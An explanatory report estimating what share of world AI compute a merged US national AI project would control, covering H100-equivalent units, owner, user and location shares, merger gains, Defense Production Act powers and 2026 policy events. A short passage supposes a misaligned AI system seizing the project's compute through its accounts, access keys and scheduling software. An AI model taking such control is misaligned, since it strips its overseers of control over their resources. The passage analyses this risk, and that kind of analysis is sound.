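# The share of world AI compute a merged national AI project would command

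## What is being counted, and why a merger would raise the share

A national AI project is a single AI development effort directed by a government, using computers that separate companies held before. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, which brought American work on the atomic bomb under one command during the Second World War. AI development today has no central command. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry. OpenAI was probably the largest user among the frontier labs, the developers of the most capable general AI models. The share that one government project would hold after taking in several of these labs depends a good deal on what one counts.

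### AI compute and its uses

AI compute is the computing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI systems, which perform vast numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as the leading examples, and puts a single chip's power draw at around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven.

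Labs use compute to train models, adjusting a model's internal numbers on large amounts of data until it performs well. They also use it for experiments, most of them much smaller than the final training run that produces a product. That final run takes less than half of research compute spending, as the title of Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* indicates. The rest of a lab's compute goes to inference, which is running finished models for customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and the other half for inference for around one billion users. So a lab's share of world compute overstates what it has for research.

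As long as people do the research, a lab with twice its rival's chips can run more experiments, but it still has to find people who know which experiments to run. If AI systems do the research themselves, chips supply the researchers too. Each working copy of an AI researcher takes some amount of compute, so a lab with the same software and twice the chips can run twice as many researchers and give each the same compute for experiments. There are some signs of this shift. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists an October 2026 finding that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. The finding doesn't show how much of the research the agents do.

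A project's total compute affects how fast it can go, while its share affects how much everyone else has left to compete with it or check it. If a project has a share *s* of the world's compute, the rest of the world has (1 − *s*)/*s* times as much as the project, which is nine times as much if the share is 10% and one and a half times as much if it is 40%. Comparing projects by these ratios assumes that all sides have equally good software. A rival whose programs do the same work on a quarter of the chips could be ahead with half the compute. Doubling the number of AI researchers also wouldn't double the rate of progress, since some of them would duplicate each other's work or wait for the same results.

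### The H100-equivalent

AI chips differ too much in speed for a plain count to be a good measure of compute. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the rated processing speed of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so each one counts as 2.3 H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 is rated at 1,299 trillion operations per second and the H100 at 1,979 trillion, so each Trainium2 counts as about 0.66 H100e.

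"8-bit" refers to the length of the numbers in the calculation. Shorter numbers are less exact, but chips process them faster. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about the automation of AI research, uses a slightly different rating, speed multiplied by the length of the numbers. The H100 scores about 15,800 (1,979 times 8). The choice of rating seldom matters much, because halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed.

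By late 2025, chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, with a total computing power of roughly 20 million H100e. The number of chips and their computing power are easy to confuse here, but the figures match only because weaker and stronger chips happened to roughly balance out.

H100e measures chips' performance on paper. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls it an imperfect proxy, and the high end of most estimates there is about twice the low end. The unit is weakest for inference, where memory and the links between chips matter as well as raw speed. An Epoch AI index from November 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, takes these into account. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6 times. Much of this error cancels in a share, because the project's chips and the world's are measured in the same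 unit. But if the project's chips are newer than the world average, the error does not cancel, and the project could run a larger share of the world's AI researchers than its share of H100e suggests.

### Owner, user and location

Microsoft has a data centre in Fayetteville, Georgia, with an estimated 769,000 H100e in July 2026. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* gives Microsoft as the owner of the chips and OpenAI, together with Microsoft, as their likely user. Suppose for simplicity that OpenAI rents all of them. There are then three correct answers to the question of whose compute this is:

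- The owner share assigns compute to whoever owns the chips, here Microsoft.
- The user share assigns it to whoever runs work on them, here OpenAI.
- The location share assigns it to the country where they stand, here the United States.

Adding the three would turn 769,000 H100e into 2.3 million. The world figures overlap in the same way. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers, the largest data-centre companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The five frontier labs with the most compute used somewhat less than half. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a study of customs records, according to which 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. These shares add up to far more than 100% because many of the same chips appear in all three.

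The 71% and 72% figures are close by coincidence. The hyperscalers own data centres abroad, and many chips in the United States belong to other companies. The location figure also varies with the method. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the American share at about 75%, but that was a share of the performance of 500 AI supercomputers in a dataset, not of all chips.

Some sites count toward an American company's share by only one measure. In its list of large sites, Epoch AI names G42 as the owner and OpenAI as the user of Stargate UAE, a data centre planned for the United Arab Emirates, and projects that it will grow to 2 million H100e by January 2028. Those chips would add to OpenAI's share by user, but not to the hyperscalers' share by owner or the United States' share by location.

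Shares on the same measure can be added once any overlap is removed. For example, Anthropic rents chips from Google, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts those chips toward Anthropic and not toward Google DeepMind, Google's own lab. The two labs' user shares can therefore be added. Google's *owner* share and Anthropic's *user* share cannot, because both include the rented chips.

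It is not always clear which chips a lab should be counted as using. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centres. OpenAI took a cut of that revenue until April 2026, but it may not have been able to switch those chips to research. Epoch AI excludes them from OpenAI's compute but includes the comparable chips for Anthropic, because Anthropic pays for them. Including or excluding such chips changes a lab's estimated compute by around 10% to 25%. For a government that wants to redirect the chips, whether a lab controls them seems a better test than whether it earns revenue from them.

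### Chips sold and chips running

The world stock is all the AI compute in existence at a given date, and its size also depends on whether chips are counted when they are sold or when they start running. Chip companies book a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a firm that assembles servers. The servers then have to reach a data centre and go into operation. In May 2025 CoreWeave, which rents out AI compute, said installation took about three months, and by the end of that year it said servers were installed "within weeks".

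A delay of a few months between sale and operation matters because the stock of AI compute is growing fast. It roughly tripled in 2025. If the stock grows by a factor *g* each year and chips take *L* years to go into operation, the running stock is the sold stock divided by *g* to the power *L*. With *g* = 3, the running stock is about 24% smaller than the sold stock if the delay is one quarter, and about 42% smaller if it is two. Epoch AI's estimates from actual sales are close to this. They put the stock sold by the end of 2025 at 20 million H100e, of which about 16 million were running if the delay was one quarter and about 12 million if it was two.

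OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e are 8.7% of the chips sold, 10.9% of the larger figure for the running stock and 14.5% of the smaller one. Only the denominator changes between the three percentages. The first percentage is mismatched because the estimate of OpenAI's compute starts from the power capacity of data centres in operation, while the stock of chips sold includes chips not yet installed. OpenAI's compute should therefore be divided by the running stock. The problem is smaller for owner shares, which usually divide chips sold to one owner by all chips sold, so the delay between sale and installation mostly cancels if all owners install their chips about equally fast.

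Subtracting chips no longer in service would also shrink the stock. Epoch AI does not do this, and expects the effect to be small because recent sales make up so much of the total.

### The share and the merger gain

The estimates rest on two ratios:

> share = compute under one command ÷ world stock
>
> merger gain = merged share ÷ share of the largest single lab before the merger

Suppose the world's stock of AI compute is 100 units, and four labs use 12, 10, 8 and 5 of them. The largest lab has a 12% share. A project that merged all four would have 35%, so the merger gain would be 35/12, or about 2.9. The share would rise without any new chips, because one management would direct the compute that four had directed separately.

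With four labs, the gain can be at most 4, and it reaches 4 only if they are all the same size. If one lab is already far larger than the rest, merging them adds little. Unlike the share, the gain does not depend on the world stock. The merged compute is 2.9 times that of the largest lab whether the stock is 100 units or 60, so uncertainty about how many chips have been sold or are running does not affect the gain, though uncertainty about each lab's own compute still does.

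The merger also widens the leader's margin over its nearest rival, which the gain does not measure. In this example, the leading lab had 1.2 times the compute of the next one before the merger. If the largest lab left outside has 4 units, the merged project has almost nine times the compute of its nearest rival. This margin matters more than the project's share of world compute if its rivals would act separately, but less if they would act together.

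The project could not use all of the merged compute for its own purposes, because customers would still want the services that run on it. The usable share is the part of the merged share that the project could use for its own research and training. If serving customers took half of the 35 units, the usable share would be 17.5%. A fair comparison with the largest lab would then use only that lab's research compute, not its full 12 units.

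### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder take control of the world despite all opposition. The holder could be a state, a company or an AI system.

The definition doesn't specify an amount of compute. A large share of compute could help a project gain such an advantage, mainly by speeding up research, but better software could also help, and rivals with armies and time to respond could prevent it. A given share might be decisive or quite harmless, depending on whether advances in AI rapidly accelerate further AI research.

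A misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could also take command of the project's compute from the government that set it up. In practice, command over compute consists of accounts, access keys and the software that assigns work to chips. If a misaligned system got control of these, it could run its own work on the chips and would have the project's whole share without building or buying anything. In the invented world above, a system that took over the largest lab would have 12 units, while three other labs would hold 23 more and could use their own AI systems against it. After the merger, a single takeover would give it all 35.

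Merging the labs does not by itself make a takeover more likely. Four labs have four sets of defences, any one of which may fail, and a single project might be more secure than any of them. A government could also cut the power to the project's data centres, if it noticed in time and the AI system had not copied itself elsewhere. The merger gain therefore measures how much more compute a successful takeover would bring, not how likely a takeover is to succeed.

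## Which compute a government could bring under one command

Proposals for a national AI project differ widely in whose chips the project would control. Some would have the government buy computing from companies that keep their chips, while others would merge the labs. As of early December 2026, the US government had not put the compute of two or more labs under one command.

### The proposals

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, made the best-known official proposal for a national AI project in November 2024. Its top recommendation, MeriTalk reported, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every cognitive task. Congress would give the executive branch money and authority for multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-center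 companies. The defense secretary would give AI goods and services a "DX" rating, the highest priority in federal defense purchasing, so suppliers would fill the project's orders before all others.

Michael Kuiken, a member of the commission, said in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the project would have to work through "contract vehicles with AI companies", and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. Under this plan, the project would command the compute it paid for. The companies would keep the chips and could use whatever capacity the government had not bought.

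Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a much larger transfer in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the leading labs to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his) and Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He expected the arrangement to resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin rather than outright nationalisation, and suggested that cloud companies, labs and the government might form a joint venture. A joint venture would pool more compute than a merger of labs alone, because the cloud companies could contribute chips that no lab rents. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach's later review of the essay's forecasts, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, and the merger is a political forecast.

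The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), President Trump's order of November 2025, describes a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", though the effort is smaller than a merged national AI project. The Department of Energy, which runs the laboratories that grew out of the Manhattan Project, is to join its supercomputers and federal datasets in a single platform for scientific research, according to Converge Digest's *The Genesis Mission*.

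That compute already belonged to the government, and it is small by the labs' standards. El Capitan, the department's fastest machine when Trump signed the order, has about 44,500 AI chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. Together they amount to less than 3% of the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025. PYMNTS lists Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI among the mission's collaborators, but collaborators keep control of their own chips.

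### What the US government did in 2026

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA), a law that gives presidents wide powers over industry, against Anthropic because the company had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. If Hegseth had carried out the threat and won in court, the Pentagon could have used Claude on its own terms, but Anthropic would still have run its own chips. He eventually labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which pushed it out of defense work rather than into a government project.

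There was also talk in 2026 of the government taking equity stakes in AI companies. The obvious precedent is the chipmaker Intel, where the government acquired a stake of about 10% in August 2025 as a passive investor without a board seat. A similar stake in OpenAI would entitle the government to part of any profits but give it no say over how the company uses its compute.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. None of its reported terms concerns sharing compute.

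A few days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, that coordinates federal agencies. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that it has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play in overseeing AI, which puts its report at about the start of February 2027. It will also recommend better ways to respond to AI-related breaches and failures, including under powers the government already has. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says the force will not work as a research laboratory. It could recommend a national project, but it has no compute and no authority over compute held by others.

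Two later events affect the prospects for a merged project without changing who owns the chips. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, so from January a Republican president would need Democratic votes for any law that merged the labs. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming committee chairs' plans to investigate AI companies. On 3 December Trump signed a law that speeds up permits for energy and infrastructure projects and makes new data centres pay for the extra power they need (Neenan, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*, 2026). The law may well lead to more American data centres, but the same companies would own them.

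### Five ways to pool compute

The table orders five forms of national project by the most compute that each could bring under one command.

| Form | Compute the project could direct | Legal basis in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary coordination | Only what companies agree to lend | Agreement between the companies |
| Priority contracts | What the government pays for | The DPA, while it is in force |
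| Equity stakes | None with a small stake; all of a company's compute with a controlling one | A sale that the company accepts, or a new law |
| Forced merger of labs | Everything the labs own or rent | A new law |
| Seizure of all large data centres | Everything in the buildings, whoever uses it | A new law |

Even voluntary coordination could pool some compute. For example, several labs might lend each other chips for one large training run. Antitrust law makes competitors wary of such deals, but section 708 of the DPA gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they act under a government-approved voluntary agreement. Section 708 has no expiry date, according to the statute's text in PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §4564*.

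Equity stakes rank above priority contracts only because a stake can be large enough to control the company. A small stake gives less command over compute than a large contract does. A government that controlled a lab would take over the lab's rental agreements, whereas with a cloud company it would get the chips themselves. The cloud company would still owe computing to the customers who had rented it.

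Merging the labs would also give the government a different set of chips from seizing the data centres. A merger would bring in the chips the labs use (the user share). These would include OpenAI's part of the planned Stargate UAE site, if the lease survived the change of control, but not the chips that Microsoft or Amazon rent to banks and drug companies. Seizure would bring in the chips located in the United States (the location share), including those rented to other companies, but not the chips in the United Arab Emirates. Since most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, seizing every large American data centre could bring in much more than merging the labs.

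### What the Defense Production Act allows

In the AI 2027 scenario, a president uses the DPA to move other companies' compute to the leading lab. Congress passed the Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, and the part that bears on existing data centres is Title I. It contains two powers:

- The priority power lets the president require a company to accept a government order and fill it before its other orders.
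- The allocation power lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary for national defense.

Congress has broadened the Act's definition of national defense over the years, as Levin (2025) of the Congressional Research Service told a House subcommittee. A military AI project would probably qualify without much difficulty.

Under the priority power, the Pentagon could order a year of computing from Microsoft, and Microsoft would have to supply it even if OpenAI had already rented the same chips. The Act protects suppliers from liability when they break other contracts to comply. The customers who lost their computing might get nothing from the government either. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court denied compensation to a company that lost a valuable steel contract because the government had requisitioned the mill's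 whole output.

The allocation power could go further. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a set-aside order makes a company reserve capacity for government orders it has not yet received. A president could try to set aside half of every cloud company's AI chips. A project that filled this capacity would have a very large user share and an owner share of zero. This is the reading of the Act most favourable to pooling, but presidents have hardly used the allocation power since the Cold War, and no court has ruled on its use for AI compute.

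The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without appreciable hardship in the civilian market. The Defense Production Act requires these findings for controlling a material's "general distribution" in the marketplace, so an order to one cloud company might not need them, but an order covering most of the country's AI chips probably would.

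The Commerce Department's rules also let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply. Amazon and Microsoft could hardly use this defence, because they rent out computing. A company that kept all its chips for its own models would have a better argument. In recent years the Supreme Court has also required clear authorisation from Congress for executive actions of great economic importance, as in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Court might not find the word "allocate" in a 1950 law clear enough to let the government command half of the cloud industry.

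The government would also have to pay for what it ordered. If computing rents for $2 per H100e per hour, or about $17,500 a year, renting as much as OpenAI used at the end of 2025 would cost about $30 billion a year. The Defense Department requested about the same amount, $30.4 billion, for all DPA programmes in fiscal year 2027, but more than half of that was for chemicals, minerals and munitions. Recent DPA spending has little to do with chips, and Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the latest money went to a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. So even a president who won every legal argument would need Congress to appropriate money for priority contracts on this scale.

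Most of the Act's powers, including all those a project would need for priority contracts, expire on 11 December 2026. Congress set this date in September's stopgap funding law, as the American Subcontractors Association noted in *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. By 1 December it had not agreed on another funding bill, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. A further extension seems likely, since Congress has renewed the Act more than 50 times, but the powers lapsed in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies can't award new priority contracts. They can arguably still place orders under existing ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*.

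In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the Act until September 2031. The bill would limit the president's use of Title I to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This limit might be weaker than it seems, because presidents can declare national emergencies on their own authority.

### Taking the data centres

None of these powers lets the government take over a data centre and run it. Title II of the original Act did allow the president to requisition property needed for national defense, on payment of just compensation. In 1953 Congress renewed Titles I, III and VII but let Title II expire, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. This history is a strong argument against reading "allocate" to mean "take", because Congress would have had no reason to write Title II if the allocation power already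 covered requisition.

A president might claim the power without a statute, as Harry Truman did in April 1952. To prevent a strike during the Korean War, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power to take the mills had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that it came from neither. Title II was still in force, but the government admitted that it had not met the conditions for using it and called the procedure too cumbersome.

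A president who seized data centres today would be in a weaker position than Truman because Title II has expired. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion that presidential power is at its lowest when the president acts against the will of Congress. In Truman's case, Congress had rejected a general power to seize plants in labour disputes in 1947. A court could treat the expiry of Title II as a similar rejection, although letting a power lapse is less definite than voting one down.

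*Youngstown* does not rule out every seizure. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. But it covers "articles or materials", and a data centre mostly supplies a service. Even a seizure that the courts later struck down could be useful to a project. The government held the steel mills for almost eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled, and if AI systems were already doing most AI research, a project could get a good deal done in that time with the country's data centres. That assumes the companies' staff would cooperate, because soldiers couldn't easily run a training cluster.

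The US government has successfully seized private infrastructure before, with the support of Congress. Woodrow Wilson took over the railways in December 1917 under a 1916 law, and the government ran them as one system until March 1920. Congress set the rent the government paid each company at its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The railway takeover is probably a better precedent for pooling compute than the Manhattan Project, which mostly built new plants. A similar law could cover data centres.

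The Fifth Amendment would require just compensation in any case. For a temporary takeover this usually means a fair rent, but in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) the Supreme Court held that the owner of a laundry the Army had used during the war could also claim for lost customers. At the assumed price of $2 per H100e per hour, a year's use of the AI chips running in the United States at the end of 2025 would cost about $200 billion, if the country had 72% of the 16 million H100e then operating worldwide. The owners could sue for this money afterwards, so compensation wouldn't necessarily delay a seizure. Payment wouldn't make the seizure lawful if the president had no authority for it.

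### Whether pooling would help

In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) argue that a single project could allocate compute more efficiently. Instead of four labs each training a similar model, a merged project could train one and use the remaining compute for experiments. But they also expect a single project to be more bureaucratic and perhaps less innovative, with fewer teams trying different approaches. They don't claim to know which effect would be larger.

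The answer depends partly on how much compute a merger would add. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, the merger gain of 2.9 in the invented four-lab example would make the project 1.7 times as fast as the largest lab had been. Bureaucracy would have to slow the project by about 41% to cancel that speedup. If speed grows only with compute to the power of 0.3, the project would be 1.4 times as fast, and a 27% slowdown would be enough. A slowdown of that size seems plausible for a project that has to combine rival teams and incompatible software under military security rules.

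A faster American project might not make the race with China safer. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a wider American lead could reduce the pressure to cut corners, but that China might speed up its efforts in response. A single project also has a smaller surface to defend against theft than several do, but thieves would have more reason to attack it because everything worth stealing would be in one place.

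Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a summary of an essay, calls the overall balance "very unclear" but offers a tentative guess that centralising would be bad, mainly because it would concentrate power. This objection is especially strong for compute, because labs with plenty of it can test each other's claims and offer customers and governments an alternative. A government could reduce the danger by leaving one or two strong labs out of the project, but it would then give up part of the speed that was the reason for pooling compute.

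## The combined share of the leading United States labs

At the end of 2025, the five American labs with the most compute used about 6.1 million H100e, roughly 38% of the AI compute running worldwide. A government that merged all five would have had about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI, the largest of them. The 6.1 million figure is the sum of five estimates, two of which are partly guesswork.

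### What each lab uses

Epoch AI published the lab estimates in September 2026. Each is a median with a 90% interval, a range that Epoch AI gives a 90% chance of containing the true figure. The labs include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI division (Meta Superintelligence Labs, or MSL) and SpaceXAI (formerly Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX).

| Lab | Compute in December 2025 (million H100e) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
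|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own disclosure of its power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chip purchases and an assumed split within Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A power figure in an OpenAI memo |
| MSL | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chip purchases and an assumed split within Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Chip counts at its own data centres |
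| Sum of the medians | 6.13 | | |

Epoch AI believes these five developers had the most compute in the world, but it chose them partly because it is more familiar with the American industry (*AI Chip Users*, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon also train large models, but Epoch AI doesn't know how much compute they use to do so. A project that also included their labs would have a larger share than the table implies.

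Epoch AI based its estimate for OpenAI on the company's statement that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. Converting that power into H100e depends on which chips use it. An Nvidia chip of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, needs about 1,450 watts including its share of server and networking equipment, so a gigawatt supports about 690,000 H100e. A GB200, from the newer Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, so a gigawatt supports about 1.2 million. Epoch AI assumed that each year OpenAI added the same mix of chips as Nvidia sold outside China. It also allowed a 10% chance that the 1.9 gigawatts included cooling and other building equipment, which would leave less power for the chips.

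OpenAI's spending offers a check on this. The company reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025. At typical rental prices, that implies 1.64 million H100e by the end of the year, only 6% below the main estimate. The agreement may be partly luck, because the same two methods give estimates about 30% apart for the end of 2024.

Anthropic has not disclosed its power capacity. The best evidence is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI had a reason to make its rival look small, so Epoch AI used a wide range, from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. About half of this power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide around 750 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 980 for the rest of Anthropic's chips. Together, the chips average 865 H100e per megawatt, for a total of 1.19 million H100e.

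An estimate based on Anthropic's spending is lower, but probably too low. Anthropic reportedly paid 42% as much as OpenAI for cloud computing in 2025, which would have bought only about 730,000 H100e at the same price per H100e. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, apparently built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100e, and a site in Mississippi that Anthropic probably also used had another 200,000. That would leave only about 60,000 for the many other chips Anthropic rented from Amazon and Google. Anthropic probably paid less per H100e than OpenAI, or got much of its capacity late in the year, so that it added little to the annual bill.

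SpaceXAI is the easiest lab to estimate because it mostly uses two data centres near Memphis, Tennessee, whose chip counts SpaceX has made public. Colossus 1 had 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells, and Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s. Together they come to 554,000 H100e, and Epoch AI added about 61,000 for smaller sites and rented chips, for a total of about 615,000. Epoch AI's documentation gives a median of 635,000, because another 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 may have been partly running by December. Using that figure would add 20,000 H100e to the sum.

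For the labs inside Google and Meta, the main difficulty is how much of the parent company's compute they get. Google owned about 4.98 million H100e, mostly its own TPU chips, and about 69% were probably running. Epoch AI assigned 46% of those to DeepMind:

> 4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.58 million H100e

The 46% combines one statement from Google with two guesses by Epoch AI. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's AI compute served its cloud business in 2025. That half includes business customers' use of Gemini, DeepMind's main model, and Epoch AI guessed that DeepMind's models used about 35% of that half. The other half runs Google's research and its own products, including the Gemini chatbot and advertising, and Epoch AI guessed that about 57% of it was DeepMind's.

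DeepMind may have had more. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated that DeepMind's training alone took roughly 40% of Google's compute. That would be almost 1.4 million H100e, not counting chips that serve Gemini to users. But such a large share would be hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement that half of the compute went to the cloud business, especially since Google's advertising business is about as large as Meta's and probably needs a good deal of compute too.

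Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, of which about 1.7 million were running. Much of this compute served recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Commentators in mid-2025 put the recommenders' share at 50% to 60%, but Meta then hired heavily for Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) and promised it more compute. Epoch AI estimated MSL's share at about half and added roughly 90,000 H100e of rented chips. It describes its range for MSL's share, 33% to 80%, as "pretty rough".

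### The merged share and the merger gain

The five labs' 6.13 million H100e are 31% of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. If chips took one quarter to go into operation, 16 million were running by then, and the labs' share was 38%. If they took two quarters, 12 million were running, and the share was 51%.

The 31% is too low, because it divides running chips by chips sold. The 51% is probably too high, because Epoch AI's medians for the labs assume a delay of about one quarter, and dividing them by the 12 million combines that short delay with a long one for the rest of the world. With a two-quarter delay, only about 55% of Google's chips and 62% of Meta's would have been running. DeepMind would fall to about 1.26 million H100e and MSL to about 0.84 million, which would lower the merged share to 47%. OpenAI's figure would also fall, by perhaps 17%, because fewer of the chips in its data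 centres would have been Blackwells, and the merged share would then be about 45%.

So 38% is the best single estimate, and a longer delay would raise it to the mid-40s, still under half. This agrees with Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis, which came before the lab-by-lab models. Epoch estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20% to 30% of running compute, and that the labs at Google and Meta had roughly another 15%.

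The merger gain over OpenAI alone is the same for all three world stocks:

> 30.6% ÷ 8.7% ≈ 38.3% ÷ 10.9% ≈ 51.1% ÷ 14.5% ≈ 3.5

The gain is this large because the labs are fairly close in size. Merging only the three labs outside Google and Meta would give the project 3.55 million H100e, about twice OpenAI's compute. Adding DeepMind would raise that to 2.9 times OpenAI's compute, and adding MSL as well would raise it to 3.5 times. If the government left DeepMind out as a check on the project, the other four labs would have 4.54 million H100e, or 28% of running compute. That would be 2.9 times the compute of DeepMind, the project's largest American rival.

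A gain of 3.5 is probably a little too high, because the largest lab may have more compute than OpenAI's median estimate. If DeepMind had 2.55 million H100e, the top of its interval, it would be the largest lab, and the gain would be only 2.8 even though the merged total would be higher. If OpenAI were at the top of its interval, the gain would be 3.0. Allowing for independent errors in all five estimates gives a typical gain of about 3.3.

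The order of the labs may also have changed since December 2025. Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending was growing faster than OpenAI's. If Anthropic catches up with OpenAI while the other labs keep pace, the gain from merging will rise, because the largest lab will make up a smaller part of the merged total.

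### From the labs to the whole country

The share is much larger if the project includes either the companies that own the chips or every data centre in the United States. The table uses stocks of chips at the end of 2025. Estimates of running chips exist only for the labs, so the shares by owner and by location are shares of chips sold.

| What the project takes in | Kind of share | Of 20 million sold | Of 16 million running | Of 12 million running |
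|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI | User | 18% | 22% | 30% |
| All five labs | User | 31% | 38% | 51% |
| The five hyperscalers | Owner | 71% | – | – |
| All AI compute on US soil | Location | About 68% | – | – |

The hyperscalers' 71% share is up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter of the world total, while all Chinese companies together had just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google's and Amazon's own chips are easy to assign to an owner, but Nvidia's are harder because Nvidia doesn't publish what each customer buys. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Nvidia has repeatedly said that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divided that half among the hyperscalers using analysts' estimates and each company's capital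 spending. The 71% for the group is therefore more reliable than the estimate of any single company's Nvidia chips.

The hyperscalers' chips also serve users very different from the leading labs. If the hyperscalers also had 71% of a running stock of 16 million H100e, they had about 11.4 million. OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and MSL used 5.5 million between them, and some of those belonged to smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave. At least half of the hyperscalers' compute was therefore used for other things, such as running recommender systems or serving smaller AI developers and other cloud customers. A government that took over the hyperscalers would have to decide which of these uses to cut off.

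Ownership of the chips is also complicated. Some data centres belong partly to outside investors, and Epoch AI credits their chips to the technology company without applying a strict legal test. Hyperscalers also rent chips. Microsoft, for example, rents them from smaller cloud companies and sells the computing to its own customers, so a national project that took over Microsoft would gain those contracts as well as the chips Microsoft owns.

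People still use the older 75% estimate from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* for the share of compute on American soil, and they sometimes draw conclusions it doesn't support. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, says that the United States "controls" about 75% of global frontier AI compute, but the estimate was of where the machines were located, not who controlled them.

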